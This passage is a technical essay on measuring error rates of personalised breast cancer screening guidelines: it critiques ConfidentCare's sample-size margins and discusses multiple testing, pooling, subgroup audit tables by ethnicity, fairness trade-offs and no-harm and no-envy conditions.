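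A false negative rate is measured only on the women with cancer, so n should be the number of cancers. Alaa and colleagues use the total number of patients. Their margin would suit a limit on missed cancers as a share of all the women in the cluster, which is a much smaller rate.

With only one candidate tree, log|H| is zero. At the paper's settings of η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, even a tree that misses no cancers needs a margin of at most 0.1, which requires log(80) / 0.02, or about 220 observations. If each observation must be a woman with cancer, the cluster needs about 2,640 women at the UCLA prevalence and 44,000 at 5 per 1,000. The published formula requires only 220 women. At the UCLA prevalence, about 18 of them would have cancer, and a tree that caught all 18 could still have a true false negative rate of up to 15%.

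ConfidentCare chooses from about 24 billion candidate trees. It has three tests and sorts each test's score into three bands. At any point, a tree can refer the patient, return her to routine screening, or order one of the remaining tests. With that many candidates and no missed cancers, the formula requires about 1,415 observations per cluster. The 25,594 women at UCLA would be enough for up to 18 clusters if every woman counted, but for only one cluster, and so one guideline, if only their roughly 2,130 cancers counted.

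Hoeffding's inequality is cautious, so these numbers overstate what a good method needs. For one fixed tree, for example, it requires 220 cancers, while the exact calculation requires 29. The mistake also doesn't prove that any of the four clusters exceeded the limit. If the clusters were about equal in size, each would have about 530 cancers, and missing 27 of those in new patients would put the upper confidence limit on the true miss rate at about 7%. But Alaa and colleagues don't give the number of cancers in each cluster, and the rate in a small cluster could easily be far less certain.

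The procedure that grows the trees uses another margin, adapted from C4.5, a standard decision tree algorithm. Here n is the number of patients in branches that end in a referral. This also differs from the number of cancers, because it includes false alarms and leaves out women whose cancers the tree missed. In the UK cohort, n would be 45 recalled women per 1,000, compared with 12 women with cancer. If n were the number of cancers, the standard version of this margin would work reasonably well, requiring about 25 cancers when the tree misses none.

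### The cluster that gets no tests

The ConfidentCare cluster that gets no tests shows another weakness in the guarantee. Its guideline sends everyone back to routine follow-up, so the false negative rate is 100% if the cluster contains any cancer and undefined (zero divided by zero) if it contains none. Yet the paper reports that all four clusters met the 10% limit.

Alaa and colleagues don't explain this. The most likely explanation is that no woman in the cluster had cancer in the test data and the software recorded the undefined rate as zero. Another possibility is that the published map of the guidelines, which shows only two of the patients' features, simplifies what the algorithm recommended.

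If none of 500 women had cancer, the true prevalence could still be up to 6 per 1,000, close to the 7 per 1,000 among UK women with the fattiest breasts. Finding no cancers would therefore not establish that the women are safe without tests. The number of patients does matter for this question, because the uncertain quantity is the prevalence.

Recommending no tests can be sensible. The USPSTF recommends routine mammograms starting at age 40, so its guideline's false negative rate among younger women is also 100%. The false negative rate is a poor measure for people a guideline does not screen. A better one is the number of cancers per 1,000 such women, with its upper confidence limit, which a panel can weigh against the false alarms and other harms of testing them. The no-test cluster also makes ConfidentCare's main result look better, since a guideline that refers nobody has no false positives.

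### What 100 repeated runs can show

Alaa and colleagues tested their guarantee by running ConfidentCare 100 times and counting the runs in which any cluster's false negative rate in the test data exceeded η. The share of such runs stayed within δ. This is real evidence for the method, because the rates came from test data and a single cluster above η made a run count as a failure.

The limit on missed cancers is a weaker check than it looks when clusters are small. If a guideline truly misses 15% of cancers and the test data contain 10 women with cancer from its cluster, it has a 54% chance of missing at most one of them and so meeting the limit. If the test data contain no cancers from its cluster, the guideline always meets the limit.

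The runs also all draw on the same 25,594 records, so repeating them cannot show how the guidelines would perform at another hospital or in later years. Each run can produce different clusters, so the check supports the procedure in general, but a clinic would need error rates for the particular clusters it uses. Even if the 100 runs had been fully independent, 5 failures would be consistent with a true failure rate from 2% to 11%.

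### Checking many clusters

A 95% confidence level applies to only one cluster at a time. If four guidelines all have true rates just above the limit, each has up to a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 20%. This chance rises with the number of clusters. The simplest remedy is to divide δ by the number of clusters. With four clusters, each needs 42 cancers without a miss instead of 29, and with twenty clusters, each needs 57. The increase per cluster is modest, but twenty clusters would need 1,140 cancers in total, or about 95,000 women at the UK prevalence.

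Ranking clusters by their observed miss rates can also mislead. If 20 clusters have 20 cancers each and every cluster's guideline has a true miss rate of 10%, two or three clusters on average will show no missed cancers. There is also a 59% chance that at least one will show a miss rate of 25% or more. A hospital that praised the guidelines with no misses and redesigned those with high miss rates would be reacting to differences caused by chance.

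*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) lists low precision, multiple testing and the tendency to read too much into extreme estimates among the main difficulties of subgroup analysis in drug trials. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity in clinical AI* (2026) found a similar problem when it looked for groups of patients about whom prediction models disagree. The signal was clearest for a broad group of heart patients and less certain for smaller groups defined by combinations of characteristics. The paper recommends that audits report their statistical power and any adjustment for the number of comparisons along with the estimates.

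### Using the same patients twice

Error rates are harder to measure when the designers choose a guideline and test it on the same patients. Suppose they try ten unrelated guidelines on the same 29 women with cancer, and each guideline has a true miss rate of 10%. There is a 38% chance that at least one of them catches all 29 cancers. If the designers keep that one, they will report no missed cancers for a guideline that is no better than the others.

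Real candidates resemble one another, which lowers the chance for any ten of them, but ConfidentCare chooses from billions. The term log|H| in its published constraint accounts for the number of candidates and raises the number of observations needed from 220 to 1,415. The margin in the tree-growing procedure has no such term. The procedure prunes branches that seem to fit noise, which helps but does not restore the guarantee.

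ConfidentCare also uses the patients to decide which clusters to keep. Some trees will pass the error check because they happened to do well on these particular women, and the algorithm then tries to split their clusters again. The more splits it tries, the more it keeps by chance.

The remedy is to set some patients aside before the clustering starts, freeze the clusters and guidelines, and measure the error rates only once on the patients set aside. A cluster then needs between 29 and 180 cancers among those patients, far fewer than 1,415. The drawback is that the algorithm has fewer patients to learn from. A guideline that fails and is then adjusted needs to be tested on different patients, because the adjustment was based on the original patients' results.

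### Options for a cluster that is too small

Designers will often find that a cluster has too few cancers to measure its error rates. The most direct response is to say so. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) describes a classifier that does this automatically. If either class, such as women with cancer or women without it, has too few examples for its check, the classifier returns no decision for anyone, even if it would have made no errors. A clinic has to give every woman a recommendation, so in practice "no decision" would mean that she gets the single guideline.

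The single guideline is a reasonable default because panels base it on evidence from far more patients, and using it avoids changing a woman's care because of a few cancers. It may still be unsafe for this cluster, since its false negative rate there is just as uncertain.

Designers can also merge the small cluster with a neighbouring one and write one guideline for both. ConfidentCare in effect does this whenever it rejects a split. The merged cluster has more cancers, so its error rate is more precise, but that rate is an average. Suppose a guideline misses 3 of 10 cancers in the small cluster and 4 of 90 in its neighbour. The merged rate is 7%, well under a 10% limit, which hides the small cluster's 30% rate. Designers should therefore decide which clusters to merge before they see the error rates, based on medical similarity and the number of cancers, so that they can't choose a merge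 because it hides a high rate.

### How borrowing strength can hide a bad cluster

The designers can also keep the cluster and its guideline but change how they estimate its error rate. A hierarchical model assumes that the clusters' true rates vary around a common average and pulls each cluster's estimate towards that average. The fewer cases a cluster has, the stronger the pull. Statisticians call this borrowing strength, partial pooling or shrinkage.

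Pooling information across groups usually makes estimates more accurate. Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, used it to measure how well a model predicted which diabetes patients would return to hospital. They drew samples of 5,000 from 96,229 hospital admissions, estimated the model's performance in each demographic group, and compared the results with the full data. Pooled estimates tended to be closer to the true values than estimates from each group's own patients, especially in the smallest groups. The pooled estimates also had narrower intervals, though these were slightly too narrow. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) also found that combining a group's own data with a prediction from the other groups gave more precise estimates. For large groups, the combined estimate matched the group's own result.

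But a cluster that really is worse than the others will also look more like them. Suppose the guidelines in the other clusters miss 5% of cancers on average, and their rates vary so little that the model gives this average the same weight as 60 earlier cancers with 3 missed. In a small cluster, the guideline misses 3 of 10. The observed rate is 30%, but the pooled estimate is

(3 + 3) / (10 + 60) = 8.6%,

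which meets a 10% limit.

If the guideline's true miss rate in this cluster is 5%, pooling has corrected for bad luck. At that rate, the chance of missing 3 or more of 10 cancers is about 1% in any one cluster, but about one in five that it happens in at least one of 20 such clusters. If the true rate is 30%, pooling has hidden a guideline that misses cancers at six times the rate of the others. Ten cancers are too few to show which is true. With 30 missed out of 100, the pooled estimate would be 21%, and the cluster would fail.

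The designers can reduce the danger by looking beyond the pooled estimate. In this example, the same model gives a 30% probability that the true rate is above 10%, so the cluster would fail a requirement of 95% confidence that the rate is at most 10%. Publishing the raw count, 3 of 10, next to the pooled estimate would also alert readers.

*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) estimated test scores for racial and ethnic groups within US states. For very small groups, strong pooling made the intervals more likely to contain the true value, but it increased the error of the estimates when the borrowed data differed from the group's own. This added error matters more for comparing clusters than for minimizing average error, because the comparison is meant to find the clusters that differ from the rest.

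In simulated data, Miller and colleagues found that a pooling model that left out interactions between characteristics, such as race and age, could do worse than raw estimates from each group's own data. They recommend checking on held-out patients whether the pooling model or the group's own data predicts the scores better, and using the raw estimates if no pooling model passes. This advice is sensible, but the check will be unreliable in a cluster with ten cancers. Miller and colleagues also warn that pooling makes the groups' estimates depend on one another, which complicates any estimate of the gap between two groups.

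### A cautious gate compared with pooling

Unlike pooling, a cautious bound penalises a small cluster for its uncertainty. The designers act on the low end of the plausible range for a benefit and on the high end for a false negative rate. Acharya and Yener compared pooling with a cautious bound in their three experiments on diabetes and sleep problems. On held-out data, they estimated what would happen if people in the chosen clusters moved to a healthier state, such as lower blood sugar.

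The table gives the estimated share of people who would be free of diabetes or sleep disturbance, using K-means clusters.

| Hypothetical change | Nobody changes | Cautious gate | Bayesian pooling | All eligible people change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High to lower blood sugar (diabetes) | 64.7% | 64.7% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| Obese to not obese (diabetes) | 67.3% | 72.5% | 75.9% | 83.5% |
| Smoking history to none (sleep) | 75.1% | 76.3% | 77.5% | 78.2% |

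The cautious gate admitted none of the four clusters in the blood sugar experiment, one of three in the obesity experiment and one of six in the smoking experiment. With pooling, the K-means allocations were the same as with no check. The gate appears to have wasted benefit, but the figures depend on statistical models of observational data, and none of the three changes is an actual treatment. If the estimated benefits were partly an artefact, rejecting the clusters would have been correct.

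Acharya and Yener suggest that a cautious bound suits costly or potentially harmful interventions, and that pooling may suit lower-risk ones, including screening. Pooling therefore fits a cluster guideline that adds a test. Guidelines that remove tests can cause harm by missing cancers, so it seems better to require the cautious bound for them.

To compare the clustering methods, the researchers resampled the evaluation patients 500 times and recalculated the difference between each pair of policies. Every 95% interval for a difference included zero. They point out that this does not show the policies are equivalent. To show equivalence, a study has to state in advance how large a difference would matter and then find that the whole interval lies inside that margin. The blood sugar experiment was far too small for this. Each policy selected only 53 people from the evaluation data, and the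 interval for the K-means result ran from 67% to 79%.

In the same experiment, K-means and a method that models the clusters as overlapping bell curves scored 73.3% and 73.0%, but only 39 of the 53 people were on both lists. In the smoking experiment, two policies scored 77.1% and 76.8%. Each selected 891 people, and 599 were on both lists, so about a third of the people on each list were not on the other.

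Small clusters can be disadvantaged even without a gate. Two methods in the smoking experiment formed a cluster of people with more epilepsy and lower incomes. The estimated benefit for them was positive, but neither policy chose their cluster, because the ranking multiplies the average benefit by the number of eligible people. A cluster guideline that allocated scarce MRI scans by total benefit would have the same bias against small clusters, even if it measured their error rates precisely.

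### Collecting more cases

Merging, pooling and cautious bounds use only the cancers already in the data. Miller and colleagues, who developed one of the pooling methods, write that there is "no substitute for better data". At the UK prevalence, a programme that screens 1,000 women from a cluster each year will see about 12 cancers annually, so it would take about two and a half years to reach 29 cancers and about 15 years to reach 180. Combining the records of ten similar programmes would cut these times to about three months and a year and a half, provided that all the programmes use the same frozen model to assign women to the cluster.

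An evaluator can estimate the false negative rate from old records faster by using only the records of women with cancer, since the rate depends only on them. She can ask a cancer registry for women with a diagnosis, find their earlier screening results, assign each woman to a cluster, and apply that cluster's guideline to what the doctors knew at the time. The sample has to include cancers that screening missed, or the estimate will be too low. It also has to include the results of every test the guideline would have ordered, but many women will never have had an ultrasound or MRI. A random sample of women without cancer is enough to estimate the false positive rate.

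## Measuring error rates for patient groups inside each cluster

A cluster that includes 200 women with cancer is large enough to estimate an error rate fairly precisely, but some patient groups in the cluster may have a very different rate. Suppose the cluster's guideline misses 16 of the 200 cancers (8%), which is under an error limit of 10%. Twenty of the 200 women belong to an ethnic minority. The guideline misses 5 of their cancers (25%) and 11 of the other 180 (6.1%).

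The cluster's miss rate stays close to the majority's because the majority has nine tenths of the cancers. If the majority's misses stayed at 11, the guideline could miss 9 of the minority's 20 cancers, or 45%, and the cluster would still meet the 10% limit. A stricter check on the whole cluster hardly helps. To be 95% confident that the true rate is under 10%, the designers could allow at most 12 misses in 200 cancers, but a guideline that missed 5 of the minority's cancers, or 25%, and 7 of the majority's would pass.

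The exact 95% interval for 5 of 20 is 9% to 49%, so the minority's true rate could be just under the limit or nearly five times as high. It is less likely that the two groups have the same rate. If the 16 misses fell at random among the 200 women, 5 or more would be in the minority only 1.3% of the time. However, across 20 such comparisons, there is a 23% chance of finding at least one gap this extreme by luck. The sensible next step is to read the five women's records and look for more of the group's cancers in other years or hospitals. These figures don't show whether the minority would do better under a single guideline.

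Alaa and colleagues could have measured error rates for each ethnic group inside each cluster, because the UCLA records include ethnicity, but their paper gives error rates only for each cluster and on average. Missing data might have limited the analysis, since two of the seven example records in the paper have the ethnicity code "U", presumably for unknown.

### The audit table

An evaluator can look for such gaps using a table with a row for each cluster and a column for each patient group. Each cell needs the number of cancers, the number missed and the interval. The invented table below has four clusters, the first of which is described above.

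| Cluster | Minority | Everyone else | Whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 20: 25% (9–49%) | 11 of 180: 6% (3–11%) | 16 of 200: 8% (5–13%) |
| 2 | 2 of 10: 20% (3–56%) | 9 of 140: 6% (3–12%) | 11 of 150: 7% (4–13%) |
| 3 | 2 of 8: 25% (3–65%) | 7 of 110: 6% (3–13%) | 9 of 118: 8% (4–14%) |
| 4 | 1 of 6: 17% (0–64%) | 5 of 80: 6% (2–14%) | 6 of 86: 7% (3–15%) |
| All | 10 of 44: 23% (11–38%) | 32 of 510: 6% (4–9%) | 42 of 554: 8% (6–10%) |

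A real table would have a column for each ethnic group, age band and so on, and one for women whose ethnicity nobody recorded.

All four clusters have observed rates under 10%. No single minority cell proves a problem, because every interval in the four cluster rows includes 10%. Only the bottom row proves one, because its interval starts at 11%. When a group is spread thinly across the clusters, the evaluator has to add up its cancers and misses across them before calculating a rate. Averaging the four percentages would be wrong, because it would give the cluster with 6 cancers as much weight as the one with 20.

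The bottom row combines four guidelines, though, so a group's high overall miss rate can have two different causes. Suppose one cluster's guideline misses 20% of cancers in both groups, and the others miss 5%. If 60% of the minority's cancers are in that cluster, compared with 10% of the majority's, the overall miss rate is 14% for the minority and 6.5% for the majority, even though each guideline works equally well for both groups. In this case, the designers need to fix that cluster's guideline. If the miss rates differ between the groups within clusters, they need to find out why the same tests or follow-up work less well for the minority.

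To tell these apart, the evaluator can multiply the number of minority patients' cancers in each cluster by everyone else's miss rate there, then add the results. In the table, this gives about 2.7 expected misses, compared with 10 observed, so the gap is inside the clusters.

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, found both patterns in the same data. They used synthetic records modelled on those behind the care-management algorithm that relied on past spending. They converted the algorithm's score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and grouped patients into "pockets" with similar values on the features that predict illness. On average, the score predicted 1.35 conditions, close to the 1.36 observed. But in the sickest pocket, which held a third of the records, it predicted 0.78 too few. That pocket held 49% of Black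 patients' records and 33% of White patients'. Within it, the score also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'.

They tested a cell only if it had at least 100 people, 10 expected cases and 10 expected non-cases, and reported the others as untested. Under that rule, the minority cells for clusters 3 and 4 would be reported as "untested" instead of "no significant difference". The rule also covers groups that are concentrated in a few hospitals. In a separate audit of intensive care records, researchers could not compare Hispanic with White patients because the Hispanic patients came mainly from about four hospitals.

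Even very large studies have few cases in some patient groups. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammogram-reading system on 115,973 UK women, 2,001 of whom had cancer. They found no systematic differences between demographic groups. But only 1,132 of the women were of mixed ethnicity, and about 20 of them had cancer if it was as common among them as overall. For this group, the system's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the first human reader's, with an interval from 16 points lower to no difference. In the companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers.

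A larger UK study is more reassuring. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* covers 306,839 mammograms. Screening with AI was no worse than screening by two human readers, within a set margin, on every measure in every subgroup, including ethnic groups. But this test compares AI with human readers within each group, so the AI can pass while serving a group badly if human readers serve that group equally badly.

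### Which errors to count

Missed cancers are usually the most serious errors in screening, but the measured rate depends on which cancers are counted. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's system missed 9% of the cancers that screening had found at the time, but 46% when they also counted cancers diagnosed between screens and at the next screen. An audit table therefore has to use one definition of a missed cancer and one length of follow-up for every group.

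Late diagnosis should have its own column because the false negative rate counts all cancers equally, regardless of stage. The counts in this column will be small. If a quarter of the minority group's 44 cancers were advanced at diagnosis, there would be 11 across all four clusters.

Needless biopsies are much easier to measure than missed cancers. At the UK prevalence of 1.2%, the 20 minority women with cancer in cluster 1 would come from a group of about 1,670, of whom 1,650 have no cancer. If the guideline wrongly refers 5% of those 1,650, the interval for the false positive rate runs from about 4% to 6%. An audit that highlights only statistically significant gaps will tend to find differences in needless referrals and overlook differences in missed cancers, even though missed cancers matter more.

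A screening rule can also fail a group at a later step, when deciding who gets extra tests. Since 2023, Pennsylvania has required insurers to cover extra scans for women with extremely dense breasts, and for women with moderately dense breasts and another risk factor, such as a lifetime risk above 20%. Mahmoud, Ehsan and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Differences in Screening Eligibility by Breast Density*, applied these criteria to 68,478 earlier mammograms at one Philadelphia hospital, using the Gail tool to estimate lifetime risk. They then looked at women diagnosed with cancer within a year of a normal mammogram.

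| | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found after a positive mammogram | 178 | 215 |
| Cancers missed by the mammogram | 35 | 17 |
| Share of women with missed cancers who qualified for extra scans | 29% (14–45%) | 0% (0–20%) |
| Share who would qualify on breast density alone | 74% (57–87%) | 53% (29–77%) |

Mammograms missed a smaller share of Black women's cancers at this hospital, 7% compared with 16%, which the researchers note contradicts other recent work. But none of the 17 Black women whose cancers the mammogram missed would have qualified for extra scans under the rule. The Gail tool put 6.4% of White women and 0.7% of Black women above the 20% threshold, and fewer Black women had extremely dense breasts. Offering scans based on density alone would have covered 9 of the 17, but about seven times as many women with normal mammograms would have qualified. Seventeen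 cases at one hospital are a small basis for changing a law, but they are enough to show that the rule needs checking in each group.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

A reader of the audit table may want every group to have the same false negative rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value, which is the share of referred people who have the disease. This is generally impossible when prevalence differs between groups. For example, if a guideline misses 10% of cancers and wrongly refers 5% of healthy women in each of two groups, its positive predictive value will be lower in the group where cancer is less common.

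| | Group with 1% prevalence | Group with 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 100 | 200 |
| Cancers found | 90 | 180 |
| Needless referrals | 495 | 490 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 585: 15% | 180 of 670: 27% |

To raise the first group's predictive value to 27% without missing more cancers, the guideline would have to cut its needless referrals from 495 to 245. Its false positive rate would then be 2.5%, half the other group's. If that rate stayed at 5%, reaching 27% would require finding about 182 cancers, which is impossible because only 100 women in the group have cancer.

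The general relation is

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR),

where p is prevalence, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the two error rates. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups and p is not, FPR has to differ, except in extreme cases such as a guideline with no false positives. Modenesi and colleagues cite a similar result from 2017 by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. A risk score that is calibrated in every group, meaning that about 2% of the people given a 2% risk have the disease, can't in general also have equal error rates across groups.

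A gap in the table between two groups' miss rates can appear even when the risk score is equally accurate for both and the guideline applies the same rule. For example, a score might give every woman a risk of either 1% or 10%, be exactly right, and lead to a biopsy at 10%. In a group of 1,000 women with 100 at high risk, there are 10 cancers among the women referred and 9 among the rest, so the guideline misses 47%. In a second group of 1,000 with 300 at high risk, there are 30 cancers among the women referred and 7 among the rest, so it misses 19%. The gap is still real for the women whose cancers were missed, but recalculating their risk would not close it. Finding those cancers would require a better test for women who appear to be at low risk, or a lower threshold and more biopsies.

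Since a guideline can't satisfy every measure, designers should decide which one takes priority before they see the results. Equal false negative rates are a poor target, because designers can reach them by making the guideline worse for the group it serves best. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, instead tried to lower the highest false negative rate in any group while keeping overall accuracy up. That seems the right aim for cancer screening too, provided that false positive rates and predictive values are also published.

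Their models predict which emergency patients will be admitted to hospital. At a Boston hospital with 160,016 adult visits, 39% of White patients' visits and 14% of Black patients' visits ended in admission, a much larger difference in prevalence than in the example above. Training the model to protect every combination of ethnic group and gender lowered the average false negative rate across those groups from 14.2% to 12.5%, while protecting ethnicity and gender separately lowered it to 13.2%. The reduction was smaller at a children's hospital, from 10.8% to 10.2%. Overall accuracy barely changed, although one measure that depends on how many flagged patients were really admitted fell slightly at the children's hospital.

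### Groups that nobody listed

An audit that checks each patient group separately can miss a high error rate in a combination of groups. Suppose a guideline misses 8 of 40 cancers in younger minority women, 8 of 40 in older majority women, none of 40 in older minority women and none of 40 in younger majority women. The miss rate is then 10% for minority, majority, younger and older women, but 20% for younger minority women and for older majority women. Lett and colleagues call this pattern "fairness gerrymandering".

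Checking every combination of patient characteristics soon leaves too few patients in each group. Five ethnic groups, four age bands and five levels of deprivation make 100 combinations, or 400 cells across four clusters. The 554 cancers in the audit table would average 1.4 per cell. An evaluator can reasonably choose a few combinations in advance on medical grounds and use a search method for the rest.

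Some patient groups, called hidden strata, don't correspond to any field in the record. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* looked for them in a mammogram-reading model. The model produced false positives 1.9 and 2.5 times as often in the two densest breast categories, and it was slightly more likely to miss cancers where the tissue looked pulled out of shape, which radiologists call architectural distortion. Race and age stopped predicting false positives once the analysis accounted for such image features. A difference in error rates between ethnic groups may therefore come from differences in image features, and designers can do more about it once they know the cause.

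Modenesi and colleagues search for such strata by dividing patients into pockets. They train many decision trees to predict the outcome in one set of patients, then group patients whom the trees often sort together. They assign a separate set of patients to these pockets and measure the errors in each, with intervals that allow for the number of pockets. In simulations with an error planted in one patient group, the method located it better than the best alternative in 15 of 17 scenarios. It did worse when the error was unrelated to anything that predicts the outcome. It also can't detect errors that cancel out inside a pocket, or faults in the recorded outcome itself.

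Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, corrects predictions instead of only looking for errors. It requires a model's predictions to be right on average, at each level of predicted risk, for every group in a large collection of overlapping groups. Suppose 2% of the women with a predicted risk of 2% have cancer, but 4% of the older minority women among them do. The algorithm raises the prediction for those older minority women to 4%, checks all the other groups again, and continues until no group at any risk level is off by more than a chosen tolerance. Lett and colleagues set the tolerance at one percentage point. Across combined ethnic and gender groups at the adult hospital, the average gap between predicted and observed risk fell from 8.3 to 6.5 points. It fell only to 7.4 points when they corrected for ethnicity and gender separately.

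Very small groups benefit little from this method. Lett and colleagues ignored any group-and-risk combination with less than 0.1% of the data, or about 160 visits at the adult hospital, to avoid fitting noise. American Indian and Alaska Native patients had only 427 visits in total, so after the algorithm divided them by gender and risk level, most of the combinations were probably below the cutoff. The review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* describes how Barda and colleagues recalibrated a heart risk score and a fracture risk score on more than a million people each. They required at least 5,000 people per combined group. At the UK prevalence of breast cancer, 5,000 women would include about 60 with the disease.

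*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that the available data and computing power determine which groups a developer can include. Outside evaluators may face a harder task than developers, because according to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), measuring how far a model is from multicalibration can take more computation than training a multicalibrated one. For a short list of groups, however, the measurement is simple arithmetic. Multicalibration concerns predicted risk rather than error rates, so a cluster guideline built on a multicalibrated score can still miss 47% of one group's cancers and 19% of another's, as in the example above.

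### Whether to use ethnicity

All of these checks need data on patients' characteristics, and ethnicity is the most disputed characteristic. Designers could use it to form the clusters, use it only to audit them, or leave it out. It is unclear which of these ConfidentCare did. Alaa and colleagues list ethnicity among the features they had for each woman, but not among the personal features used for clustering.

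The best argument for using ethnicity to form clusters is that leaving it out can hurt the people the omission is meant to protect. When Kerlikowske and colleagues removed race from a model for advanced breast cancer, many Black women who went on to develop the disease dropped out of the higher-risk categories. Ethnicity can also correct for poor records. MDedge's *Race Adjustments in Algorithms Boost CRC Risk Prediction* reports that a bowel cancer model predicted better when it accounted for racial differences, including in the quality of family history data. "No affected relatives" is weaker evidence of low risk if relatives' diagnoses often go unrecorded. According to *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), Manski and colleagues answer the objection that race is a social category, not a biological one, by arguing that a predictor only has to be associated with the outcome, whatever the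 reason.

Critics point out that many race-adjusted tools have directed attention and resources towards White patients. Ethnicity often stands in for things that doctors could measure directly. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) tested this on equations that predict healthy lung function. In UK data, adding race to a model that included height cut the error for Black people by 47%. When the model also included sitting height, waist circumference and immigration status, adding race cut the error by 25%. In US data, the reduction from adding race fell from 30% to 1% when the model included the two extra body measurements, but was 11% when it also included immigration status. Measuring these factors directly therefore replaces much of what race contributes, though not reliably all of it.

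Including ethnicity may also help little in practice. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues studied risk predictions for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025). HealthDay's *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* (2024) reports that including race and ethnicity brought a smaller benefit than expected, partly because most people got the same decision either way. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023), the same researchers write that people whose recommendation changed were mostly borderline cases, for whom screening and not screening had similar value. The researchers expect larger benefits where care is rationed, which would include a programme with too few MRI slots.

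Removing race from clinical algorithms has had mixed results. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that race-neutral lung equations probably improved the detection of lung disease in Black people, but describes warnings that removing race could widen gaps elsewhere. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) examined a calculator for urinary infections in young children, whose developers replaced race with fever duration and previous infections. The calculator then found infections at more equal rates in Black children and others. Among 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a urine test by catheter and 7 lost one. Among 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one. Yet the estimated value of the outcomes barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499 on a scale where higher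 is better. The researchers derived that value from the costs of care, so it may leave out much of what matters to a child or a parent.

Some would go further and stop using ethnicity even for audits. Their best argument is that the data are crude and that collecting them encourages doctors to treat race as biology. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a physician describes having to guess or ask whether a patient was "Black, White, or other". Filling gaps by having software guess a patient's race would make this worse. *When algorithms infer gender* cites scholars who reject such guessing.

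But a system can still infer ethnicity when it is left out of the data. The same article describes research by Gichoya and colleagues, whose models could identify patients' self-reported race from medical images, which clinicians cannot do. A model without an ethnicity variable can also make different errors for different groups. In *Same Hospital, Different Outcome*, one such stroke model predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients in northern Israel and 15.6 among Arab patients, but the actual numbers were 31 and 10. The numbers are small and the evidence of a difference is borderline, but nobody could have checked for one without knowing the patients' ethnicity. This seems a decisive reason to record ethnicity for audits, preferably as patients describe it themselves.

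Using ethnicity to form clusters is harder to defend than using it in a risk score. A risk model estimates from the data how much weight to give ethnicity, but K-means has no such step. ConfidentCare scales every feature from 0 to 1. If ethnicity were coded 0 or 1, two women who differed only in ethnicity would be as far apart as the youngest and oldest women in the data would be if they differed only in age. The clusters could end up as little more than ethnic groups. With more than two ethnic groups, a single numerical code would also place some groups arbitrarily between others.

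A risk score that includes ethnicity, such as the current Gail tool, gives ethnicity a more sensible weight, if the score is accurate for the group. Designers can test whether ethnicity is worth including by building the clusters with and without it. They would count the recommendations that change, as in a stability check, and how many of each ethnic group's cancers occur among the women affected.

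## Comparing cluster guidelines with a single guideline, group by group

In the audit table above, four cluster guidelines together miss 10 of a minority's 44 cancers (23%), compared with 6% of everyone else's. Clustering may not be the cause of this bad result. The cluster guidelines have helped the minority if a single guideline would have missed 14 of the 44 cancers, but harmed it if a single guideline would have missed only 6.

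The gain from personalisation measures this difference. For any group of people, it is

error rate under the single guideline − error rate under the cluster guideline.

If the single guideline misses 14 cancers in the minority, the minority's gain is 32% − 23%, or 9 percentage points. If it misses 6, the gain is 14% − 23%, or −9 points. Under the cluster guidelines, the gap between the minority and everyone else is about 16 points in both cases, so an evaluator who audits only those guidelines can't tell whether they helped the minority.

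### Two conditions for every group

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, proposed two conditions that a personalised model should meet. They were thinking of models that use characteristics such as sex, age band or HIV status, and they argued that people who disclose such information should get more accurate predictions in return. They compare the personalised model with a generic one, trained in the same way but without those characteristics. Writing R_g(h) for the error rate of model h in group g, h₀ for the generic model and h_g for the personalised model as it treats group g, the conditions are:

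- **No harm:** R_g(h₀) − R_g(h_g) ≥ 0 for every group. No group does worse than it would under the generic model.
- **No envy:** R_g(h_g′) − R_g(h_g) ≥ 0 for every pair of groups g and g′. No group would do better if the model treated its members as belonging to another group.

With cluster guidelines, the single guideline corresponds to the generic model and the clusters correspond to the groups. The no-harm condition is that no cluster does worse under its own guideline than under the single one. The no-envy condition is that no cluster does better under another cluster's guideline than under its own. With four clusters, the evaluator makes 4 comparisons for no-harm and 12 for no-envy, and with twenty clusters, 20 and 380. The evaluator can make the same comparisons for a patient group inside a cluster, for example by checking whether the minority women in cluster 1 would do better under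 cluster 2's guideline.

Envy between clusters is a sign of a badly built guideline, because the designers already had a better one. It also gives patients a reason to misreport their characteristics. A woman who learns that her cluster gets no mammograms, for example, might claim a family history of breast cancer to get into another cluster. Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that if a model meets both conditions, people do best on average by reporting their characteristics truthfully.

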